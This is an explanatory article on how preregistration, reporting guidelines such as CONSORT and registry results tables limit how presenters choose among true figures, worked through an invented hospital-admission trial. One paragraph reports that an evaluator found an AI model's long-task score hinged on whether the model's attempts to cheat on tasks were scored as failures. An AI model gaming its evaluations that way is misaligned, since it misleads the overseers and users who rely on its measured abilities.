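# Preregistration and fixed reporting templates as limits on presenter discretion

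## Which choices does a presenter of true figures have?

*Presenter discretion* is the freedom to choose which true figures to report and how to express them. The presenter may be a drug company with a finished trial, a ministry that has evaluated its own programme, or an AI developer with a set of test scores. Almost any study produces more true figures than a headline can hold, so the presenter has to choose. A presenter who chooses after seeing the results can leave readers with a false impression even though every number is correct. Researchers, journals and regulators therefore use preregistration, reporting guidelines and mandatory results tables to settle some of the choices beforehand.

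### An invented trial

An invented trial, which later sections also use, tests whether a new treatment keeps people out of hospital. Investigators randomly assign 1,000 people to the treatment and 1,000 to a control group. After 12 months they have data for 900 people in the treatment group and 950 in the control group; the rest withdrew, moved away or stopped answering. The 900 had 18 hospital admissions and the 950 had 27, with nobody admitted more than once. Among the 900, the 700 who completed the treatment had 9 of the 18 admissions.

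| Who counts | Treated | Control | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone randomised | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 27 of 1,000 (2.7%) | 33% | 0.9 points |
| Everyone with data | 18 of 900 (2.0%) | 27 of 950 (2.8%) | 30% | 0.8 points |
| Completers against all controls with data | 9 of 700 (1.3%) | 27 of 950 (2.8%) | 55% | 1.6 points |

The reductions come from the unrounded rates. For example, the relative reduction in the top row is (2.7 − 1.8) / 2.7. A press officer could write that the treatment cuts admissions by a third, by 30%, or by more than half. The officer could also write that it prevents a hospital stay for fewer than one patient in a hundred, which is just as true but sounds like very little.

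### Outcome, comparator, denominator and effect

The *outcome* is the quantity that investigators measure to judge success or harm, including how and when they measure it. Here it is admission to hospital within 12 months. The investigators might also have recorded deaths, days in hospital or quality of life, each at several dates. Real trials often offer that much choice. *Methods to identify and prioritize patient-centered outcomes* looked at 19 trials of gabapentin, a drug for nerve pain. All 19 covered pain intensity, 11 sleep, 7 quality of life and 4 mood. The sources also described hundreds of potential harms, many more of them in non-public documents than in public ones.

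A presenter can change how large an effect looks by choosing which follow-up date to report. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reprints, as an example of good reporting, a table from a trial of exercise after surgery. The table gives the rates of moderate to severe pain at all three follow-up dates: 31% in the usual-care group and 18% in the exercise group at six weeks, 23% and 17% at six months, and 31% and 16% at twelve months. A presenter free to report only one date could have shown a gap as small as 6 percentage points or as large as 15.

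The *comparator* is the treatment, system or baseline against which the presenter sets a result. A randomised control group is a good comparator because chance alone decides who is in it. The 55% headline loses that advantage because it compares only the treated patients who finished the course with all controls who had data, including any who would not have finished it. The headline leaves out the 200 treated patients who had data but did not finish. They had the other 9 admissions, a rate of 4.5%, well above the controls' 2.8%. The treatment may have made them ill, causing them to stop, or they may have been sicker to begin with.

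People who stick to a treatment tend to do better even when the treatment is inert. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* describes an analysis of women on placebo (a dummy pill). Those who took less than 80% of their pills had twice the hazard (roughly, the rate over time) of hip fracture and 1.56 times the hazard of death. Another study it cites found that faithful placebo takers also had fewer motor vehicle accidents, which a dummy pill is unlikely to prevent. More likely, careful pill-takers differ from other people in many ways, and comparing completers with everyone else means attributing the effects of those differences to the drug.

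Some analyses of completers address a reasonable question. In the Coronary Drug Project, a large heart-disease trial, 20.0% of patients on the drug clofibrate died within five years against 20.9% on placebo, and about a third of each group took less than 80% of their medication. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* recounts that the investigators reasonably asked whether the overall result hid a benefit for those who took the drug as intended. Patients who took their placebo faithfully also survived better in that trial, and some statisticians concluded that only analyses of everyone randomised should be trusted. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, dispute this and argue that an analyst can validly adjust for adherence with suitable methods. The 55% in the invented trial is an unadjusted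 proportion that happens to make the treatment look better.

The *denominator* is the number of people, tasks or occasions by which the presenter divides a count. Each choice of denominator is defensible. An intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone randomised, in the group to which they were assigned, and Hopewell and colleagues describe it as widely recommended. But dividing 18 by 1,000 assumes that none of the 100 treated patients without data went into hospital. If nine of them did, and none of the 50 controls without data did, the treated total would rise to 27 and the effect would disappear. Counting only patients with data instead assumes that they resemble the patients without data. Such assumptions are common because missing data are common. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of four leading medical journals in which the median trial lacked the outcome for around 9% of participants,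 and an estimate of 23% for trials in palliative care. The invented trial lacks it for 7.5%.

The last choice is how to express the result. The *absolute effect* is the difference between two rates. The *relative effect* is the ratio between them, which presenters usually turn into a percentage reduction. When everyone randomised is counted, a 33% reduction and a reduction of 0.9 percentage points describe the same difference of 9 admissions. At that absolute effect, doctors would have to treat about 111 people for a year to prevent one admission.

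Readers respond differently to relative and absolute figures. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk* calls the problem statistical framing: clinicians are more inclined to prescribe a drug described as halving the risk of death than one described as lowering it from 2% to 1%, although both descriptions can fit the same drug. In *Communicating Absolute Fracture Risk Reduction and the Acceptance of Treatment for Osteoporosis*, 23.7% of participants who had accepted a treatment based on its relative benefit declined it after seeing the absolute benefit. Asking the same people twice may account for part of the change, but the direction agrees with the earlier work. Relative figures still have a legitimate use, because the absolute difference depends on how common the event was to begin with and so carries over less well from one population to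 another. Hopewell and colleagues conclude that neither form is enough alone.

### Why checking each figure does not help

A fact-checker given the 55% headline would ask for the data, find 9 admissions among 700 completers and 27 among 950 controls, repeat the division and approve the sentence. She would approve the other headlines too, because she checks whether each figure is correct, not how the presenter chose it. Readers, however, take a reported result as typical of what the study found. If the presenter worked out several results and printed the largest, its size depends partly on the treatment and partly on how many results there were to choose from. Three ways of counting patients, two ways of expressing the effect, four outcomes and three dates allow 72 true headlines.

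The choice also affects the usual test of whether a result could be luck. A *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, assuming the treatment does nothing and the rest of the statistical model holds. By convention, researchers call a result *statistically significant* when its p-value is 0.05 or lower, but this doesn't measure how large or important the effect is. In the invented trial, a standard test of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.17 for everyone randomised, 0.24 for everyone with data and 0.03 for the completers. Only the result for completers is significant, and that comparison discards the randomisation.

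In *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association's statement of principles, Wasserstein and Lazar argue that readers cannot interpret results properly whenever a researcher chooses what to present because of the results and does not disclose the choice and its basis. Their argument does not depend on the researcher lying. They want researchers to disclose every analysis they ran and how they selected the ones they report. For the 55% headline, that would mean printing the other two rows of the table beside it.

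Presenters of AI test results have the same latitude. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the model could complete half of the tasks that take a person 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure. If cheating counts as success, the figure rises to more than 270 hours, which is beyond what METR considers reliable. METR disclosed this dependence, but a presenter with something to sell might have published only one of the figures.

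### Three devices for fixing the choice

*Preregistration* is a time-stamped public record of a study's questions, outcomes and analysis, which researchers make before they know the results. *The preregistration revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2018) recommends it as a way to separate predictions from explanations that researchers find after looking at the data. The Center for Open Science's *What is Preregistration?* explains that the same data cannot both suggest a hypothesis and test it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Research Preregistration 101* describes the plan as a dated file in an online archive, which nobody can edit and which researchers can share with reviewers. The *pre-analysis plan* is the detailed part that sets out how researchers will turn the data into results. For the invented trial, it would name the denominator. Researchers can still run other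 analyses if they mark them as unplanned.

A *reporting guideline* is a list of items that a report must contain. The best known is CONSORT, for randomised trials, which first appeared in 1996 and whose current version, from 2025, has 30 items. According to *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025), the developers collected possible changes from the research literature and other guidelines, put them to 317 participants in a three-round Delphi survey (a repeated questionnaire that lets a panel move towards agreement), and then discussed them with 30 invited experts. The guideline governs disclosure more than method. An author has to state which patients each analysis includes, but Hopewell and colleagues state explicitly that CONSORT does not prescribe correct methods for every trial. Editors, peer reviewers and readers can all check a manuscript against the list.

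In a *mandatory results table*, a regulator or registry sets the rows, columns and units, and the presenter fills in the figures. The main example comes from ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial registry, which opened in February 2000 and, according to COGR, an association of research institutions, added a results database in September 2008. The regulation, eCFR's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016), requires whoever is responsible for a covered trial to submit a table for each primary and secondary outcome. Each table must give the number of people analysed in each group and explain any difference from the number assigned. In the invented trial, a sponsor who analysed 900 treated patients would have to explain why the other 100 were left out. The National Institutes of Health may query apparent errors and inconsistencies, and the sponsor then has 25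 days to correct or address them. The regulation forbids sponsors from submitting false or misleading information to the registry, with civil penalties, but this ban does not cover a press release about the same trial.

All three are *templates*, forms that specify what a report must contain. They differ in who fixes the presenter's choices and when, and in who checks the finished report against them.

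| Device | When | Who fixes it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | Before the results | The researchers, who are usually also the presenters | Reviewers and readers who open the registered plan |
| Reporting guideline | The list exists in advance; authors answer it once they have results | A panel of outside experts | Editors and peer reviewers, where a journal uses the guideline |
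| Mandatory results table | The layout exists in advance; the sponsor fills it in after the trial | The regulator sets the layout; the sponsor defines the outcomes | The registry, for apparent errors and inconsistencies |

Preregistration and reporting templates have complementary weaknesses. Preregistration happens before there are any results, so nobody can favour the largest one, but it leaves the decision to the person with the most to gain from it. A guideline or a results table comes from someone with less at stake in the trial, but the presenter completes it after seeing the results. One trial can be subject to all three, and they depend on one another. Under CONSORT, for instance, authors report the outcomes they specified in advance, which is of little use if nobody recorded them.

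Each device also has a *template author*, whoever decides what the template asks for, and fixing the form of a report may hand the presenter's choices to that person rather than remove them. In the invented trial, if the plan names everyone randomised as the denominator, the 55% figure cannot be the main result. But a sponsor who expects many patients to drop out could write a plan that compares completers with all controls, register it a year early and follow it exactly. The 55% figure would then be true and preregistered, but no less misleading than before.

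## How does preregistration remove those choices?

Suppose a trial measures ten independent outcomes and the treatment affects none of them. Each comparison has a 5% chance of reaching p < 0.05 by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. An investigator who chooses her main outcome after seeing the results therefore has about a 40% chance of announcing a significant effect for a useless treatment. If she has to name one outcome beforehand, the chance falls to 5%. Some of the other nine may still be significant, but she can't present one of them as the effect she set out to test.

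Olken (2015), in *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans*, imagines an economist with 100 outcomes and a programme that has no effect. On average, five outcomes will be significant, and about half of those will be in the direction the economist wants. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one significant result in that direction is about 92%. Real outcomes tend to be correlated. For example, a patient who has been in hospital is also likely to report a poor quality of life. With ten such outcomes, the chance of a significant result by luck is lower than 40%, but usually still well above 5%.

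Researchers who want several main outcomes can use a stricter threshold. The simplest method, the Bonferroni adjustment, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each of ten outcomes would have to meet a threshold of 0.005. This makes real effects harder to detect. Olken also suggests averaging the outcomes into one index, though he warns that policymakers may not know what to do with a change in an index. Both methods require researchers to disclose every outcome they measured. A researcher who measured ten outcomes but reports only three will divide by three, and readers can't tell unless someone recorded all ten in advance.

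### From plan to report

Investigators first write the plan, then file it in a public registry, which stamps it with the date. In the American Economic Association's registry, for example, they enter the primary outcomes, the experimental design, the method of randomisation and the sample size. According to *In Praise of Moderation* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2020), this registry also date-stamps every later change. Authors who fear that rivals will copy their idea can keep the detailed plan private for a time and still prove to an editor when they filed it.

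The next stage is data collection, when statisticians in drug trials often finish the detailed part of the plan, provided that nobody has separated the data by treatment group. In the invented trial, they could learn that there were 45 admissions among 1,850 patients with data, but not that 18 were in one group and 27 in the other. Olken recommends running the analysis programs on such pooled data with a made-up random assignment, which exposes outliers and coding problems before anyone knows which group they favour. He concedes that this works less well when staff and participants know who got the treatment. For example, staff who notice that the pupils in a tutoring scheme seem happy might add a measure of happiness to the plan.

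Finally, the investigators run the planned analysis and report the result for every registered outcome, whichever way it came out. They also disclose each *deviation*, meaning any difference between the registered plan and what they did or reported. Banerjee and colleagues suggest a short separate document, the "populated PAP", that reports the results of the planned analyses and explains any that the researchers could not produce. The date stamp doesn't ensure that researchers do any of this, and they often depart from their plans without saying so.

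### What a plan has to specify

"Hospital admission" is too vague to define an outcome. In 2011 Zarin and colleagues proposed five elements that a complete definition needs, and American trial regulations and the CONSORT guideline later adopted them. *Outcomes in Cochrane Systematic Reviews Addressing Four Common Eye Conditions* (Saldanha, Dickersin and colleagues, 2014) lists the elements much as they appear here.

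| Element | What it settles | In the invented trial |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The subject of the outcome | Use of hospital care |
| Measurement | The instrument, or the event that investigators record | Overnight admission for any cause, as patients report it in interviews |
| Metric | The value for each patient | Whether the patient had at least one admission |
| Method of aggregation | How to combine the values in a group | Percentage of patients |
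| Time point | When to measure | 12 months after randomisation |

The choice of metric made no difference in this trial because nobody was admitted to hospital twice, so the number of patients admitted equals the number of admissions. The investigators could not have known that when they wrote the plan. If a few control patients had each been admitted six times, a presenter free to count either patients or admissions would have had two very different results to choose from.

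Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance for defining outcomes in clinical trials*, describe a registered outcome that names only a depression questionnaire (the PHQ-9) and four dates. It meets medical journals' current registration requirements, yet up to 27 different results would be compatible with it. The investigators could report the score on one date, the change since the start, or the share of patients on one side of a cutoff. Ying and colleagues therefore propose defining an outcome by six elements. Two of these replace the method of aggregation: whether each patient's value is continuous or categorical, and what cutoff applies, if any. The plan states separately how to summarise a whole group.

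Vague outcomes are common. Saldanha and colleagues examined 145 outcomes in plans for systematic reviews of eye treatments and found that only 15 had all five elements. One plan defined an outcome only as "Quality of life". These plans were for reviews of trials, where there was less pressure to be exact than in the trials themselves. A full definition doesn't need much space. The protocol *Efficacy of neuromuscular electrical stimulation as a therapy for sarcopenia*, for a trial in dialysis patients, gives each outcome a row in a table with one column per element.

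Even when the outcome is fully specified, investigators can still choose which patients to count. All three rows of the first table on the invented trial use the same outcome at the same date and differ only in which patients they include. The plan therefore also has to specify the analysis population and how patients with missing data will be handled. It must include the statistical model, which is the calculation that turns the data into an estimate, and any *covariates* (characteristics such as age for which the model adjusts). It also needs a *decision rule*, fixed beforehand, for which results will count as support for the claim. Without one, an investigator with a p-value of 0.17 can still write of a promising trend. *Free Energy Heuristics (2026)*, a paper on human decision-making, registered the model, the one quantity that would decide its hypothesis, and the rule by which the hypothesis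 could fail. It also listed further checks and ruled out using them to rescue a failed prediction.

### The Pre-SPEC framework

A plan can mention all of these and still leave room for *p-hacking*, which means trying several analyses and reporting those that reach statistical significance. Kahan, Forbes and Cro (2020), in *How to design a pre-specified statistical analysis approach to limit p-hacking*, propose five requirements for the analysis of a trial's primary outcome, which they call Pre-SPEC:

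1. Specify the analysis before recruitment begins.
2. Name a single primary analysis, and label any others as secondary.
3. Plan each aspect, at least the population, the model, the covariates and the missing data.
4. Give enough detail for a third party to carry out the analysis alone.
5. Where a choice has to depend on the data, fix a rule that leads any two people to the same answer.

The first is stricter than the practice Olken describes, because outsiders usually can't verify what investigators had seen by the time they wrote a later plan. For the fourth, Kahan and colleagues recommend writing the actual computer code and trying it on invented data. Olken's version is to give the plan to two programmers, who should produce the same outcome data without asking any questions. A small omission can make a plan fail such a test. In the invented trial, a chi-squared test of everyone randomised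 gives a p-value of 0.17, or 0.23 with a textbook refinement called the continuity correction, so a plan that says only "chi-squared test" allows either result.

A rule for missing data is an example of the fifth requirement. If more than 5% of patients lack the outcome, the investigators will use multiple imputation, which draws plausible values from a statistical model. Otherwise they will analyse only the patients with data. In the invented trial, 7.5% of patients lack the outcome, so the investigators would use imputation whatever the result. Kahan and colleagues add that such rules can still distort an estimate, for instance when the data are used to choose which covariates go into the model, and they prefer plans that don't need them.

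Kahan and colleagues also critique the analysis section of a real protocol. The investigators wrote it before recruitment and chose a single overall strategy, which satisfies the first two requirements. But they planned to keep certain covariates if these were "significant or quasi-significant", without defining the second term, and to transform the outcome if its distribution seemed to require it. They did not say how they would handle missing data. Kahan and colleagues rewrite the section to keep every such covariate, rule out transformations, and specify the rest in a few lines of code.

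That protocol was not unusual. Kahan and colleagues draw on two reviews, one of 70 Danish trials from the mid-1990s and one of 100 protocols published around 2016. Between 66% and 77% of protocols did not cover missing data, and between 27% and 47% did not specify the analysis population. In 19%, investigators could use their own judgement to choose the final model after seeing the data.

### A vague plan and a binding plan

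The investigators in the invented trial might have registered this:

> We will compare hospital admissions in treated and control patients, using appropriate statistical tests and making suitable allowance for missing data.

"Treated patients" could mean the 1,000 assigned to the treatment, the 900 with data or the 700 who completed it. A press officer could use any of the three headlines and claim that the trial followed its registered plan. A binding plan takes a paragraph:

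> The primary outcome is the percentage of patients who report at least one overnight hospital admission, for any cause, within 12 months of randomisation. We will analyse everyone randomised, in their assigned group, and count patients without data as not admitted. We will compare the two percentages with a two-sided chi-squared test, without continuity correction or covariates. We will claim that the treatment reduces admissions only if the treated percentage is lower and p is below 0.05. We will report the absolute difference, its 95% confidence interval and the relative reduction. As a check, we will repeat the analysis using only patients with data.

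| Headline | Vague plan | Binding plan |
|---|---|---|
| "Cuts admissions by a third" | Yes | No. The 33% may appear as an estimate, with the statement that the trial did not show a reduction |
| "Cuts admissions by 30%" | Yes | No. The 30% may appear as the planned check, beside the main result |
| "Cuts admissions by more than half" | Yes | No. The 55% may appear as an unplanned analysis, with that label |

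The binding plan makes 33% the main estimate, but it also prevents the investigators from claiming that the treatment works, because the p-value of 0.17 fails the decision rule. They must also report the absolute reduction of 0.9 percentage points with a confidence interval (roughly the range of effects that fit the data) from 2.2 points fewer admissions to 0.4 points more. The treatment may still be useful, but this trial was too small to establish that.

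Counting patients without data as not admitted is a questionable assumption, even when it is registered. But registering it stops the investigators from adopting it because they liked the answer, and the planned check shows readers how much the result depends on it. A plan can meet all five Pre-SPEC requirements and still be unfair, because they test whether the plan leaves choices open. The sponsor who registers a comparison of completers with all controls a year in advance, and supplies the code, meets all five.

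### Registered Reports

Someone other than the sponsor has to read that plan while there is still time to change it. In a *Registered Report*, a journal arranges this through two stages of peer review, which Pick, Takola and colleagues describe in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*. At the first stage, researchers submit their introduction and methods before they collect or analyse the data. Reviewers look for faults in the design, and the journal either rejects the paper or gives it *in-principle acceptance*, a promise to publish it whatever the results are if the researchers follow their plan. At the second stage, after the researchers have carried out the study and submitted the complete paper, the editor and reviewers check it against the accepted plan and consider whether any deviations have been disclosed and justified.

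Ordinary preregistration does not guarantee any of this. A registry accepts a poor plan as readily as a good one, whereas a first-stage reviewer could tell the sponsor to compare everyone randomised. Second-stage reviewers are also expected to read the registered plan, which other readers may never open. In-principle acceptance changes researchers' incentives too. Journals have tended to prefer significant results, which gives researchers a reason to search for significance and to abandon studies without it. Once a journal has promised to publish the invented trial, a p-value of 0.17 does not hurt the investigators' chances of publication there, although a sponsor with a product to sell would still prefer 0.03.

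The procedure relies on researchers reporting dates honestly. Those who have already analysed their data could submit a "plan" they know will succeed. Pick and colleagues treat that as deliberate misconduct, which is harder to drift into than p-hacking.

### How registration spread

Analysis plans became routine in drug approval before public registries did. Guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration issued in 1998 called for companies to fix the analysis of a confirmatory trial before they separated the results by treatment group. Regulators saw those plans, but they were mostly not public. ClinicalTrials.gov gave the United States a public register in 2000, and registration became common once journals and the law required it. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which represents several of the leading medical journals, made prior registration a condition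 of publishing a trial. Ying and colleagues quote its aim, "to prevent selective publication and selective reporting of research outcomes". In 2007 the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act required registration for many American trials of drugs and devices, and required sponsors to report results to the registry.

Economists copied the idea of a registry in the early 2010s. The American Economic Association launched its registry in 2012 according to Banerjee and colleagues, two of whom sat on the committee that created it, or in 2013 according to Sarfati and Vilfort (2025) in *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans*. By January 2020 it held 3,165 trials, but researchers had registered only 1,153 of them before the intervention began. The other registrations may help show which trials exist, but they came too late to count as preregistrations. About a third of trials also had a separate analysis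 plan, and a random sample of 25 such plans ranged from one to thirty pages.

Psychologists adopted preregistration mainly to guard against p-hacking. Most psychology studies need no regulator's approval, and the practice spread without any law. Pick and colleagues cite surveys that found 0% to 3% of social science articles used it in 2014–2017. By 2022, the share in psychology was between 7% and 16%. In ecology and evolutionary biology, an informal count put the share below 1% in 2023.

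### Do plans suppress discovery?

Many economists accept the case against data-mining but still object to detailed plans, because researchers learn from results they did not expect. Olken imagines a paper with one main table and ten follow-up tables. Each can come out positive, negative or zero, and the result determines what to test next, so covering every path would require specifying 3^10, or 59,049, analyses in advance. Some early plans in economics ran to more than 50 pages and still left out what turned out to be important. Olken also repeats a joke by the economist William Easterly about a rigorous evaluation of Columbus's voyage. The evaluation finds that sailing west has no effect on reaching the Indies, and it may not mention America because nobody had preregistered it as an outcome.

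Sarfati and Vilfort discuss a less fanciful case from ordinary fieldwork. Researchers running an experiment on sleep among the urban poor had registered daily net savings as a main outcome. Participants then withdrew large sums just before the study ended, which made net savings a poor measure, and the researchers argued for using deposits instead. A rule against all deviations would have held them to a measure they no longer trusted. Banerjee and colleagues add that such a rule can prevent some experiments altogether, because a partner organisation may offer only a short window and writing a plan takes time away from designing the survey.

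In *Pre-analysis Plans Have Limited Upside, Especially Where Replications Are Feasible*, Coffman and Niederle (2015) favor putting more of the effort into repeating studies. They calculate that three to five replications are enough to correct very inaccurate beliefs, even when some replicators are modestly biased. Their argument is good when applied to cheap laboratory experiments, but weaker for a year-long trial with 2,000 patients, which nobody is likely to run five times.

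The usual reply to the objection is that researchers with a plan may still report whatever they find, as long as they label unplanned results as exploratory. In the invented trial, the 200 treated patients who stopped early had an admission rate of 4.5%. A plan might never mention that comparison, yet doctors would want to hear of it, and they would know from the label to treat it as a reason for another study. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents (2026)* makes the same reply and accepts that plans have drawbacks, but judges them smaller than those of a literature with an unknown false-positive rate.

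Olken doubts that the reply is enough, because the next study often never takes place. He points out that the US National Science Foundation had about $100 million for all of social and economic science in 2013, while drug trials receive billions each year. If exploratory results are the only evidence anyone will ever have, a journal that treats them as second-rate discards knowledge. He seems to be right about this, but it leaves the question of how far to discount an exploratory result, which has a partial answer.

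Sarfati and Vilfort base the correction on the reason for reporting the result. No correction is necessary if the reason had nothing to do with the data, such as the arrival of a better statistical method, but the correction can be large if the researchers would have reported the result only if it was significant. Suppose that was the reason for reporting the completers' result in the invented trial, which has an unrounded p-value of 0.032. When a treatment does nothing, 5% of comparisons have a p-value below 0.05 and 3.2% have one of 0.032 or lower. About 65% of the comparisons these researchers would report (3.2 in every 5) would therefore look at least this strong by luck. This makes the corrected p-value about 0.65, before any allowance for the lost randomisation. A p-value far below the threshold would hardly change. The method requires an honest account of why the researchers reported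 the result, and Sarfati and Vilfort assume that researchers want to give one.

Most of the critics are writing about academics who are curious about their data. Banerjee and colleagues think the short entries in the economics registry are enough for many such studies, but make an exception where a funder, partner or investigator has a substantial stake in the result. They suggest this is why drug regulators are so strict. Olken sees a benefit for the researchers too, because a government that has agreed beforehand how to judge its programme will find it hard to ask them to report a more favourable outcome once the results are in.

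## Does preregistration change what gets reported?

Finding out for certain whether preregistration changes what gets reported would require assigning researchers at random to preregister or not. Most studies have instead compared published work with and without preregistration. Any difference could come from the preregistered plans, but it could also come from the kind of researcher who writes a plan, the questions such researchers ask, or something else that changed in the same years.

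### Heart trials before and after 2000

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) reviewed 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Investigators had registered all of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

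One would expect this if investigators used to pick their main outcome after seeing the results. The later trials offer some further support. In 12 of the 25, investigators reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If neither of the two successful trials was among those 12, 14 of the 25 teams (56%) could have announced a benefit had they been free to choose their main outcome this way, almost exactly the earlier rate.

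Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed (60% before, 64% after), so tougher comparators probably don't explain the difference. Drug companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more likely, if anything. Two explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

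The earlier investigators also tended to measure intermediate signs, such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, which are easier to change than the number of deaths. This doesn't seem to explain much of the difference between the periods. By a rough count from the paper's tables, among trials that measured deaths, heart attacks and similar events, 7 of 14 found a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterwards.

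More seriously, registration and publication date coincide completely, so no analysis of these trials can separate their effects. The registrations were also weaker than the word "preregistered" suggests, because most investigators probably registered after their trials had begun, though perhaps before they saw the results. Judging by their first funding, 18 of the 25 later trials had started by 1999, and ClinicalTrials.gov did not open until February 2000. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design does not allow causal inferences. Registration plausibly explains part of the fall from 57% to 8%, but these trials can't show how much.

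### Registered Reports

The contrast in psychology is just as large. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 71 published Registered Reports, which journals had accepted before the results were known, with a random sample of 152 ordinary hypothesis-testing papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

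The 96% is suspicious even without the comparison. Researchers often aim for 80% *statistical power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size if it exists. If every hypothesis in the ordinary papers had been true, studies with that much power would have supported 80% of them. To reach 96%, psychologists would need much larger studies and almost no false hypotheses. The coders counted partial support as positive, which may account for some of the excess, but authors and journals were very likely leaving out failures too. A rate of 44% is less strange, because studies with 80% power and a 5% chance of a false positive would produce it if about half of the hypotheses were true.

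The format may not have caused the whole gap of 52 percentage points. Researchers choose whether to submit a Registered Report, and they may prefer the format for testing a hypothesis they doubt or repeating an experiment whose published result they distrust. Positive results would then be rarer in Registered Reports even if nobody had ever p-hacked. The format also both fixes the analysis and removes the journal's preference for positive results. Scheel and colleagues suggest that less publication bias, fewer false positives within studies, or both plausibly explain part of the gap, but their comparison can't show which matters more.

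According to *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026), parapsychologists used a prototype of Registered Reports long before mainstream psychologists adopted the format, and those reports also contained fewer significant results than ordinary articles. The difference is in the same direction as the later finding, but here too authors were not assigned to one format or the other.

### Preregistration without a promise to publish

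Ordinary preregistration, where the journal doesn't promise to publish the results, has a much weaker record. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology* (2025), van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 others, matching each pair by shared literature. All the preregistered studies had earned a badge from a journal or a prize from the Center for Open Science, and none was a Registered Report. On average, 69% of results were significant in the preregistered studies, compared with 68% in the others. Effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

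Finding no association does not show that there is no effect. If the figure for the other studies is 68%, the 99% confidence interval puts the figure for preregistered studies anywhere from about 55% to 79%. That range includes a moderate benefit, but not a drop as large as the one from 96% to 44%. The counting method may also have hidden a difference. For preregistered studies, the researchers counted only results that matched a hypothesis in the plan. The other studies had no plan, so the researchers counted nearly every result in the results section, including minor ones that the authors had less reason to massage.

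Preregistered studies had larger samples, with a mean of about 960 participants against 537 and a median of 216 against 116. Researchers who preregistered were also more than twice as likely to have calculated beforehand how many participants they needed. This may be because preregistration forms ask for the sample size, or because careful researchers both preregister and recruit more people. Either way, it complicates the comparison, because larger studies detect more true effects, which could offset a fall in false ones. The result stayed the same after adjusting for sample size, so the difference in sample size is probably a minor issue.

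Economists often register a trial without attaching an analysis plan, so the two steps can be studied separately. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examines 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021. It classifies 83 of the articles as preregistered, 44 of them with a pre-analysis plan. Its main method, the *caliper test*, compares the number of results that just reach significance with the number that just miss it. Without any selection, the two numbers should be about equal. A surplus of just-significant results suggests that authors searched for significance or that journals preferred it, but the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

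Registration alone made almost no difference. Among results with p-values between roughly 0.014 and 0.14, those from registered trials were 2 percentage points less likely to be significant, which is well within chance. Among registered trials, however, results in this range were about 10 points less likely to be significant if the authors had filed a plan. Brodeur and colleagues also estimate that a significant result was 2.09 times as likely to be published as a non-significant one without a plan, and 1.38 times as likely with one.

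These numbers support the idea that detail is what matters, with several reservations. The 10-point difference appears at the usual 5% threshold but disappears at the 10% threshold. Brodeur and colleagues added this unplanned part of their study after suggestions from seminar audiences and other researchers, and they label it exploratory. Trials with a plan also did not differ significantly from trials with no registration at all. Registered trials without a plan stood out, so the gap may partly reflect something wrong with them. Brodeur and colleagues also warn that the association might not survive if journals made plans compulsory, because authors who now write one voluntarily may already be more careful.

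### Late registration and vague plans

A plan can only restrict investigators if they file it before they know the results, and in medicine many still don't. Cristea, Naudet and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, drew a random sample of 130 health trials published in 2024. Investigators had registered 69 (53%) in time, either before the trial began or less than 30 days afterwards. An older estimate for trials published between 2005 and 2017 was 21%, so practice seems to have improved, although the two studies may not be strictly comparable. Of the other 61 trials, 27 were registered late and 28 did not mention registration. Two papers gave the registration number of a different trial.

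The median delay was 632 days. The invented trial followed patients for 12 months, so investigators who recruited everyone within a few months would have had all their data well before day 632. They could then have registered whichever of the three denominators they preferred, and a reader who saw only a registration number would not have known. At least 24 of the trials that missed the deadline still appeared in journals whose instructions required timely registration.

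Registering on time helps little if the registered outcome is vague. Brodeur and colleagues contrast a registered outcome of "health outcomes" with one of "incidence of cardiac arrest". They compared the outcomes economists reported with those they had registered, and found that about a third of the estimates concerned an outcome the registration did not mention. The match rate was slightly higher for vague registrations (74%) than for specific ones (68%). Researchers with vague registrations may not have followed their plans more closely, since almost anything counts as a health outcome, so counting mismatches favors vague registrations.

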